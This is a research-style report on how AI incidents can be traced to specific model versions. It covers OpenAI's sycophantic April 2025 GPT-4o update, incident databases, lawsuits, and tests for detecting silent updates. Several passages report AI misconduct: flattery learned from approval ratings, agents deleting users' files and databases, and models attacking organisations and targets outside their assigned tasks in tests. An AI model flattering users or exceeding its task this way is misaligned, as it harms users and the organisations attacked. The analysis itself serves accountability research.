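None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The gap was surprising because OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

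The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well on that test. Measuring daily return visits has a similar weakness, since people may come back more often to a chatbot that praises them.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found that the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees described a clearer warning to the newspaper's Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but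 in both, OpenAI had a warning and released HH anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

### How silent the update was

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, announced the update on X, McLaughlin invited feedback there, and OpenAI's release notes have an entry dated 25 April. Yet OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that "we didn't proactively announce it", because it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. It also admitted that its release notes had lacked information about the changes. OpenAI probably meant that it had not told ChatGPT users in general, many of whom would never see a post on X.

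The larger problem was that OpenAI's description of the update gave users no reason to expect more flattery. OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes", but did not mention the additional reward signal, the more recent data or the testers' doubts. Users could learn from the announcement that the model had changed on about 25 April, but by the definition used here, the update still counts as silent with respect to its most important effect.

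The system prompt change of 27 April was harder to find. McLaughlin posted about it on X, but the release notes have no entry between the update of 25 April and the rollback notice of 29 April. Someone using only those notes would not know that HH had run with two different system prompts, or that its rollout had begun on 24 April.

The notes also don't record when OpenAI published each entry. On 27 March, Willison (2025) complained that the only release notes for that day's GPT-4o update were a single tweet, and on 25 April Neowin reported that OpenAI had not yet shared a change log. The release notes now have entries for both dates. Those entries may have appeared later the same day, so a complete list today does not prove that users had the information when they first used the new version.

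### Whether the model became more capable

OpenAI claimed that the April update improved GPT-4o's problem-solving in STEM, but it published no new benchmark results to support this. Neowin reported that this was because the improvements were harder to quantify.

OpenAI's automated evaluations, which included mathematics and coding, "generally looked good", and HH was among the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence. This is indirect evidence that HH was not obviously worse than the March version, but it doesn't show how much better it was, or whether the difference was large enough to matter.

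The March version has a little more support. The newspaper's account of why OpenAI refused to roll back any further implies that staff valued that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Willison also noted that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their responses. But people vote partly for what they like and partly for what is correct, so the ranking is weak evidence of capability for a model that tends to flatter.

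The episode is a poor test of whether more capable models fail more often, because the change in capability from the March version to HH is unknown, although sycophancy clearly increased.

### What OpenAI promised about notice

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to proactively tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates.

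OpenAI's release notes clearly improved for a few months. On 12 May 2025 it gave even a small change to GPT-4o's image instructions its own entry. On 7 June it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode might occasionally reduce audio quality, and on 13 June that improved search might produce longer responses. On 15 August it made GPT-5's personality warmer and reported that internal evaluations had found no increase in sycophancy. Users had lacked this kind of information in April: the intended change in behaviour, its risk and the result of a relevant test. The August entry appears in the ChatGPT release notes but not in the model release notes, so users still had to know which notes to check.

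OpenAI did not consistently keep its promise to give notice. It broke the promise about four weeks later with the o4-mini snapshot, and again in January 2026 when it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time. It disclosed both changes only afterwards.

OpenAI seems to have stopped keeping its promise to explain limitations when it releases the updates most like that of April 2025. Between January and May 2026, it published five notes about changes to the style or quality of its Instant models, the fast models that handle everyday conversation in ChatGPT. The notes describe intended improvements, such as fewer teasing phrases at the end of a response, but none describes a known weakness or reports a test for sycophancy. OpenAI may have found no weaknesses, but users cannot tell from the notes whether it looked for any.

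## What do incident databases record about versions?

Incident databases usually record the product and sometimes the model, but the main public ones appear to have no field for the model version. Someone looking for all the harms attributed to the April 2025 GPT-4o update could not find them by searching for that version.

### How a record is built

The AI Incident Database stores reports separately from the incidents they describe. Each news article, court filing or company statement is entered as a report with its own title, author, date and text. An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new one. Incident 1487, which concerns allegations that ChatGPT helped a man plan a shooting at Florida State University, has 47 reports.

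Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check five things before they create an incident record: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether the harm is more than an ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. The second condition allows that "the exact model may be unknown", as long as the source establishes that AI was involved. Requiring the exact model would exclude many serious cases, including the overdose in Incident 1370.

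The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in four fields:

- the developer, who built or supplied the system;
- the deployer, who chose to use it in that setting;
- the harmed or nearly harmed parties;
- the implicated systems, which can be products, models or broader kinds of technology.

ChatGPT belongs in the last field, alongside the general classes "large language models" and "chatbots". These classes help people find comparable incidents, but they are broader than the product, let alone a version of it. Editors can add a model's name if a source gives it, and the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4* page shows that GPT-4 has its own tag. But a search for that tag will miss any ChatGPT conversation in which GPT-4 answered but nobody named the model.

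A missing model tag may mean that the model is unknown or that nobody looked for it. The guide discourages "Unknown" tags, and editors who revise an older record for an unrelated reason do not have to research its implicated systems.

The guide lists "updating a model" among the corrections that editors can record as a response to an incident. A record could therefore include the update that fixed a fault without identifying the faulty version.

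### Fourteen ChatGPT records

In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page included summaries of 14 incidents. Two name an underlying model. Incident 729 concerns spam and pornographic phrases in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary, and Incident 677, about people who got chatbots to play a boyfriend, mentions "ChatGPT 3.5" and GPT-4. None of the 14 gives a snapshot or any other version identifier.

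These records are illustrative and were not randomly sampled. The page groups them by ChatGPT's role in the incident, with the most heavily reported first, so widely covered cases are probably overrepresented. The summaries are also short and may omit models named in the underlying reports. The model hardly matters in at least two cases, one about a Mac app that stored conversations unencrypted and the other about scammers who imitated ChatGPT's subscription service.

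Some other records name a model in their titles. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI large language models* page includes Incident 1569, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt, and Incidents 1671 and 1672, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a startup founder's files and a software engineer's database. People who build software are more likely than most ChatGPT users to know which model they are using. If that is why the last two records are more precise, records that name a model will overrepresent technical users, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

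Only four of the 14 records list ChatGPT under implicated systems, where Atherton and McGregor write that products generally belong. Seven list it as a developer or deployer and three as a harmed party, so a researcher who searched only the implicated systems field would miss 10 records. The field is probably newer than many of the records, since *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) does not include it in a comparison of the database's fields based on data from May 2024.

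### What an incident's date refers to

Researchers may not be able to work out the version from an incident's date, because the conversation with the chatbot may have taken place much earlier. Editors are supposed to use the date of the harmful event or, in an ongoing episode, the date of the first harm. If they can't establish either, they can use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report.

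Incident 1375 is dated 10 February 2026, the day of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant the same day. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had reviewed the suspect's violent chats and banned the account before the attack, so the update came too late to affect those chats. Someone matching incidents to release notes by date might still connect the update to the incident.

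Two of the four records that list ChatGPT as an implicated system are dated before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Incident 1118, about North Korean workers who used false identities to get jobs at Western companies, is dated 1 January 2021. Incident 968, about a Russian disinformation network, is dated 24 February 2022. These dates are reasonable for campaigns that lasted years, but they can't be used to identify a version of ChatGPT.

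### When two incidents involve the same system

The version also affects how the database groups incidents. In 2022 its editors expected popular AI systems to produce far more incidents than the editors could describe individually. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) therefore proposed the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same intelligent systems as one already in the database. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint repeatedly misidentified people, for example, the first case would get a full record and editors could add the others as numbered variants.

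The current guide still requires the same intelligent system and substantially similar causes and harms. It does not define when an updated product becomes a different system. Suppose ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of two people who had both chosen GPT-4o, one on 20 April 2025 and the other on 26 April. The first person would probably have been using the March version, and the second HH, the version OpenAI soon withdrew. The incidents involve the same system if "system" means the product, but not if it means the model version.

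If editors treat all versions of a product as one system, they may group failures with different causes and hide the fact that an update introduced a fault. If they treat each version as a separate system, they need information they rarely have. Atherton and McGregor advise that when the system in either event is unknown, linking the two as related incidents is usually safer than calling one a variant. Applying that advice to unknown versions would rule out most ChatGPT variants and leave editors with the workload that variants were supposed to reduce.

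The guide's definition of an AI system fits the product better than the model alone, because a system can include interfaces, tools and human operators as well as the model. An editor could still separate the two incidents by their causes, but would first have to know that the update had changed the model's behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues also wanted variants to provide many examples of inputs that had led to harm, for developers to use in safety testing. A harmful prompt is still a useful test even when the model version wasn't recorded, but if today's model answers it safely, the tester can't tell which update made the difference.

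In section 11.4 of their guide, Atherton and McGregor warn that products can change substantially under the same brand name, and that researchers should not assume a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. This is good advice, but products can change much faster than that example suggests. GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed twice in under a week. The warning appears in the guidance for researchers, and the guide has no matching instruction for editors to look for the version.

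Routine merging of duplicate tags could even remove information about models. The database has a tool that suggests duplicates when tags have similar names, so it could suggest merging "GPT-4" and "GPT-4o", which differ by one character. Editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor caution that tags with similar names may not refer to the same thing, but their examples of differences that should prevent a merge do not include successive models or versions.

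### How other databases compare

Three other public collections have similar limits. AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, recorded more about the system than the AI Incident Database did when Agarwal and Nene compared the two. The OECD's monitor is based mainly on news articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds its own analysis to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it starts with the same gaps.

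| Database | Source of its entries | What it records about the system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions that editors review | Developer, deployer and implicated systems |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions that the repository reviews | Developer, deployer, system name, technology, purpose and a year labelled "Released" |
| OECD monitor | News articles, with AI-generated summaries | Usually the product, in the title and summary |
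| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Alleged entities, with added ratings of risk, severity and confidence |

AIAAIC's "Released" field would not be precise enough to identify a version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI announced six updates to that model in its first year. But AIAAIC may include some faulty updates that the AI Incident Database would leave out. For example, AIAAIC has an entry headlined "ChatGPT 'goes crazy', speaks gibberish", but a similar fault would probably not qualify for the AI Incident Database, because Atherton and McGregor generally exclude degraded performance unless it has meaningful consequences.

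An OECD entry can combine events that have little in common except the product. *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) covers an overdose in California, the poisoning of two men in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. Even if investigators identified the version in each case, a single version field could not describe the whole entry. The overdose appears to be the one in Incident 1370, which also has its own OECD entry, so a simple count could include the same death twice.

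An entry can also attribute harm to an update without identifying it. To explain why the monitor counted the event, the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) cites an article's claim that "the ChatGPT update" led to hospitalisations and three deaths. The summary does not specify which update, so a reader might assume, without evidence, that it was the April 2025 update.

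### What reporting forms ask for

Incident databases can publish only the details that someone collects. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These included forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by cybersecurity organisations such as CERT and MITRE, and by incident databases, as well as a reporting framework proposed by the OECD. The researchers compared each system's scope, fields and rules for sharing reports. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

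The shortest form, for reporting security flaws to OpenAI through the platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields. The longest had 53 and was for MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database's form had 19 fields and AIAAIC's had 10.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, where the user accessed it and the user's location. Yet most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave further details to open-ended fields. Longpre and colleagues do not say how many systems this includes. The companies running the models want this information from the person reporting a flaw, which suggests that they cannot always recover it easily themselves.

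The survey's measure is also lenient. A form counts as collecting "system identification" if it asks for something like "GPT-4" or "Claude 3.7 Sonnet", which are model names. The researchers built a new form, also called FLARE-AI, and the "version" field in their sample report contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", another model name. Adding a version field would therefore achieve little unless people knew what to put in it.

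### Why the version is missing

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public sources, such as news reports, legal allegations and company disclosures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between information that is unavailable to an editor and information that is unattainable. Version information may be unavailable because a company knows exactly which weights and configuration it was running but does not disclose them. It may be unattainable if the company did not keep adequate logs or someone destroyed them. Mandatory reporting would help more with undisclosed information than with missing logs.

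The people who supply the public evidence rarely know the version either. Longpre and colleagues note that users of online software often cannot see which version they have. A bereaved parent or a journalist will therefore usually just call the system ChatGPT. Security researchers who tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form asked for an "unknown" option in fields that required specialist knowledge, including the one for the specific AI system.

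Long-running incidents are even harder to attribute. Paeth and colleagues observe that they can involve several successive models, each with its own possible causes of failure.

Editors are right not to fill in missing version tags by assuming that a ChatGPT user had the default model on the date of the incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from a system's style or general popularity, and the same reasoning applies to versions. A guessed tag would look identical to one taken from a court document. Wrong guesses would also inflate the incident counts of default models, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that those models caused more harm. Leaving the tag out loses little, because researchers can still make the same assumption in their own analysis, where others can see and challenge it.

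A record can also become more precise later. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the tags when a system becomes known, so editors could add the model to an old record if a lawsuit or company report identified it.

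## How can an incident be traced to a version afterwards?

The provider's record of a reply is the best evidence of which version produced it. People outside the company rarely see this record, so they usually work from weaker evidence, such as the model name in a saved chat or the date of the conversation. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they identify the version, starting with the strongest.

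| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The version behind each reply, and often the system prompt, settings and tools | Anything the provider did not record or has deleted |
| API response metadata | The model identifier returned with a reply, often a dated snapshot | The version, if the identifier has no dated snapshots |
| Model label in a saved chat | The model name attached to the conversation | Which version of that model answered |
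| Date matching against release notes | Which versions were in use at the time | Which of them answered during a rollout, an A/B test or an unannounced change |
| Replay on an archived snapshot | Whether that version can produce a similar reply, and how often | That it produced the original reply |
| The model's own statement | At most, the model name it was given | The version |

An investigator will often combine records. For example, a saved chat with timestamped messages provides a model name and a date, and release notes may then narrow the name to one or two versions.

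### Provider logs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log everything that enters or leaves the model and the software around it, along with timestamps, session identifiers and a model identifier. If a provider does this, an investigator only has to look up the conversation to identify the model version. OpenAI can already find a conversation's logs when a user includes the conversation ID in a complaint.

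The logs may no longer exist when someone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Lawsuits tend to be filed much more than 30 days after an incident. Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) on 26 August 2025, 137 days after the death of their son Adam. A conversation saved in a user's account may outlast the logs, but it may not record the system prompt or the exact model version.

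A court can order a company to hand over records it would rather keep private. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (December 2025) objected to such orders in a federal case, calling the disclosure "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" that a US district court had ever ordered. The company was concerned about users who had no part in the case. An investigator who wants to know which versions answered one person, and has the consent of that person or their family, needs far fewer records.

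In a lawsuit, the company that holds the logs is usually the defendant. Its records are still the best evidence, but the other side has good reason to want an independent expert to check them.

### API metadata and saved chats

When software requests a reply through an API, the provider normally returns information about the reply along with the text. OpenAI's API includes a model identifier, and for a request to the alias gpt-4o, this identifier names the dated snapshot that produced the reply. A developer who saves these responses has a record that does not depend on how long OpenAI keeps its own.

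This works only if the versions have different names. The identifier chatgpt-4o-latest has no dated snapshots, so it can't distinguish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from an earlier one. The metadata may also not show faults outside the weights. The requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025 still reached Claude Sonnet 4, so the model name would have been correct and would not have revealed the fault.

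Most people who report harm from a chatbot were using a consumer app and have no API metadata. They may have a saved chat with a model label, which rules out some models. But a label such as "GPT-4o" covers every version released under that name, and ChatGPT's router may have sent some messages to another model.

People can also garble model names when they copy them. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes a federal judge's ruling of 13 April 2026 that refers to "GPT-o4". The judge almost certainly meant GPT-4o, the model usually at issue in lawsuits over ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also offered o4-mini in the summer of 2025, so someone who saw only the ruling could not be sure. It is unclear whether the court or the news site made the error.

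### Date matching

Date matching means comparing the time of a conversation with the periods when each version was in use. Anyone can do it with public release notes, which makes it the most practical method for consumer chatbots. The result depends heavily on how precise the date is.

Suppose a record attributes a harmful reply to GPT-4o and gives the date only as "April 2025". HH, the sycophantic version, replaced the March version over 24 and 25 April, and OpenAI withdrew it over 28 and 29 April. If users were switched at a steady rate both times, the average user had HH for about four days. If the person used ChatGPT equally on all 30 days of the month, the chance that HH was running at the time of the reply is 4/30, or about 13%.

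This calculation assumes that HH was no more likely than the March version to cause such an incident. If HH instead caused them five times as often, each of its 4 days would count as much as five ordinary days. HH would then have a weight of 4 × 5 = 20, compared with 26 for the other 26 days, and the chance that HH was running would be 20/46, or about 43%. More generally, if HH caused such incidents *k* times as often, the chance is 4*k* / (4*k* + 26).

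| Assumed value of *k* | Chance that HH was running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4/30, or 13% |
| 2 | 8/34, or 24% |
| 5 | 20/46, or 43% |
| 10 | 40/66, or 61% |

The 43% depends on the factor of five, which is only an assumption. HH becomes the more likely of the two versions only if *k* is above 6.5. Using the 43% as evidence that HH was more dangerous would also be circular, because the calculation assumes that it was.

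The value of *k* should also reflect how often people report incidents. The April update was widely publicised, so someone harmed during those few days may have been more likely to suspect the chatbot and report the harm. In that case HH would be overrepresented in the records even if it caused harm no more often than the March version.

A more precise date helps much more than a better estimate of *k*. A GPT-4o answer from 26 April almost certainly came from HH, and one from 10 April almost certainly came from the March version.

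The example also assumes that GPT-4o gave the answer. Many records name only ChatGPT, which offered several other models in April 2025, including o3 and o4-mini from 16 April. If there is an 80% chance that GPT-4o answered, the 13% falls to about 11%.

Release notes can also be incomplete, as OpenAI's were for HH's revised system prompt. If the notes list only one version in use on a given day, an unannounced version may also have been in use.

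### Replay and the model's own statement

An investigator can also replay the original conversation on an archived snapshot and see whether the model responds the same way. Ezell and colleagues write that this requires the model version and runtime environment used in the incident. They also recommend that incident reports include details such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed, a number that lets the software repeat those random choices.

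Outsiders can't meet the first requirement for GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because neither the March 2025 version nor HH has a dated snapshot. A researcher who replays an April 2025 conversation on the November 2024 snapshot is testing a different version. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators secure access in serious cases, which could solve this problem if the company has kept the old weights.

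A few harmless replies to a replayed prompt do not rule out a version. If a version gives the harmful answer 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 replays will all be harmless (0.98^50). A harmful reply does not prove that the version caused the incident either, because other versions might have produced it too.

The result of a replay can also depend on how much of the conversation it includes. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with a single prompt, but scored only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests probably differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that someone who replays only the last message of a long chat could wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Ideally, a replay would include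 the whole conversation and any saved memories.

Replay is therefore a weak way to identify a version. It is much more useful once an investigator knows the version, because they can run the same conversation on two versions and compare how often each gives a harmful answer.

A model's answers about its own identity are the weakest evidence. A language model cannot read a version number from its own weights. Its answer comes from text it learned in training or from information the provider puts in the conversation, such as a model name in the system prompt. An answer given at the time may therefore correctly identify GPT-4o, but there is no reason to expect it to distinguish HH from the March version.

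### Raine v. OpenAI

Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o contributed to a death. In June 2026 OpenAI was facing at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The dates often rule out the sycophantic update of April 2025 as the version involved.

According to both of the Raine family's complaints, Adam died on 11 April 2025. He was 16, and his parents allege that his last exchange with ChatGPT took place early that morning. OpenAI began releasing HH, that month's update, to everyone on 24 April, 13 days later, so the general release cannot have caused his death. HH could have been involved only through the earlier A/B test, which reached a small number of users and for which OpenAI has given no dates. This is unlikely, but only OpenAI's logs could rule it out completely.

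By date matching, the last conversation most likely involved the March version, released about two weeks earlier. Adam had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, and OpenAI announced four updates to GPT-4o between then and his death, so he could have used four versions. His parents allege that ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him by January 2025, which means that much of the conduct they complain about came before the March version.

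Their case concerns GPT-4o as a whole and does not depend on the April update. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to encourage psychological dependency, with a memory for personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt. They also allege that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch the model in May 2024.

The family's amended complaint may cite an admission about the wrong version of GPT-4o. It quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The quotation appears to come from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the April update. If so, it describes a version released after Adam died, not the one he used. It may still be relevant, since OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the March version was sycophantic too.

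The other passage concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The parents allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards on 12 February 2025 by removing suicide and self-harm from the document's list of disallowed content. They say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. But publishing a new Model Spec doesn't by itself change a deployed model, and OpenAI's release notes list no GPT-4o update between 29 January and 27 March. OpenAI may already have trained the January version on similar rules, or may have changed the system prompt without a note, so the document's date alone cannot establish when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

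OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters. It also said the model had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. TechSpot quotes the company's claim that his misuse caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. These arguments are about cause and responsibility, so OpenAI could make them whichever version was running.

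### Carrier v. OpenAI

A later case covers more versions. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Alice began using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, that GPT-4o became her default model in May 2024, and that ChatGPT responded appropriately until updates changed its behaviour. The table matches some exchanges in the complaint to OpenAI's release notes.

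| Date | ChatGPT's alleged response | Most likely version |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Encouraged her to contact a crisis line or someone she trusted | GPT-3.5, if she had not changed models |
| January 2025 | Fairly neutral, and encouraged her to seek human contact | A version of GPT-4o from September 2024, November 2024 or January 2025, depending on the day and her plan |
| 21 April 2025 | Took her side in a dispute with her girlfriend's mother | The March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
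| 1 June 2025 | Offered to be the person who would "sit in the darkness" with her | The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, after the rollback |

None of these exchanges took place while HH was in general use. This matters most for the 21 April exchange. Kristie Carrier describes the April update as making GPT-4o even more sycophantic, then uses this exchange to illustrate the model's tone by the end of the month. But the exchange took place three days before the rollout began, so it is evidence about the March version unless Alice was in the A/B test.

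Her mother also alleges that OpenAI released a series of updates from April to July, including improvements to memory. OpenAI's model release notes list no new GPT-4o weights after the rollback, but a change to memory could have altered the replies without them. The March version is therefore the most likely to have been in use on 1 June, but the full configuration remains unknown.

IBTimes UK reports that, according to the lawsuit, Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and her death. If the dates of all these messages are available, an expert could sort the replies by version and check whether they became worse after a particular update. This comparison would have the advantage of holding the user constant, but Alice's distress may have deepened over the same period, and ChatGPT had more of her earlier conversations to draw on. Replaying the same messages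 on each version would be the best way to separate these explanations.

### "An earlier version"

OpenAI has also cited a change of version in its defence. The parents of Sam Nelson, whose overdose is the subject of Incident 1370, sued the company on 12 May 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. They allege that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about drugs before GPT-4o but gave him advice and specific doses afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

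The reply is probably true, but it does not identify which version was involved. Nelson used ChatGPT for about 18 months, and by May 2026 OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from the product entirely, so "an earlier version" could mean any version he used. OpenAI could have made the statement from the dates alone, without checking its logs. The statement also implies that current versions are safer, but outsiders can't test this by comparison because they no longer have access to the versions he used.

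### When someone holds the logs

Attribution is much easier for an organisation that ran the models itself. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic could tell which models its tests had used. Date matching would not have identified the internal model, because unreleased models do not appear in public release notes.

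Tracing the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took longer. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had the records, but someone there first had to suspect that the company's own systems were involved.

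METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody could get these figures from news reports or release notes. An outside investigation also reduces reliance on the company's own account, although it still depends on what the company recorded.

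The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had the simplest task because it knew before each test which model it was running. In a simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute could calculate these rates because it counted every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. But it tested Astra before release and with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the 29.2% applies to that configuration and not to the one OpenAI released.

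## Can outsiders detect a change that nobody announced?

Outsiders can often detect an unannounced change to a model they reach through an API if they were already collecting its replies before the change. The cheapest tests cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint (the address to which software sends requests), but they usually show only that something changed and roughly when. Detecting that a rare harmful behaviour has become more common takes thousands of queries. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT are harder to test than APIs.

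### The 2023 study of GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two snapshots of the model that OpenAI had dated March and June of that year. The researchers sent both snapshots the same prompts through the API and scored the replies.

Their best-known result came from the first version of the study, in which they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. The March snapshot answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

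However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested both snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its capabilities in its first, very expensive round of training, which companies don't repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterwards (train it a little further), which can change how it responds to a particular prompt without removing the underlying ability.

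Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers when they revised the study later in 2023. The table shows the share of each group that GPT-4 labelled correctly, calculated from their results.

| Numbers | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The revised results support the objection. The June snapshot did much worse on primes and much better on composites because it called almost every number composite. Its overall score was 51.1%, close to chance.

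The March snapshot's 84.0% may not reflect real skill. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range Chen and colleagues used, end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, which probably explains why the March snapshot did so badly on their composites. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic mistakes.

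The clearest change was that GPT-4 stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Between March and June, its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but made almost no difference in June. On the study's programming task, the share of replies that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June snapshot had added text around its code, and that the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

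The study is therefore good evidence that behaviour can change sharply between versions, but weak evidence that GPT-4 became less capable. A change in behaviour can still cause an incident, even if the model would have done better with a different prompt. However, the study did not detect a silent update, because OpenAI had given the two snapshots different names and the researchers knew they were comparing different versions.

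### Comparing two sets of replies

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two different replies don't prove that anything changed. To detect an unannounced change, a tester needs to collect many replies from each of two dates, or from each of two endpoints, and test whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

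Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies to the same prompt position by position and count how often they match. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two replies from March match at 12 positions on average, and so do two replies from June, but a March reply and a June reply match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if the model had not changed. To check whether chance could explain a 6, the tester can shuffle the March and June labels many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that large, the tester concludes that the two sets differ.

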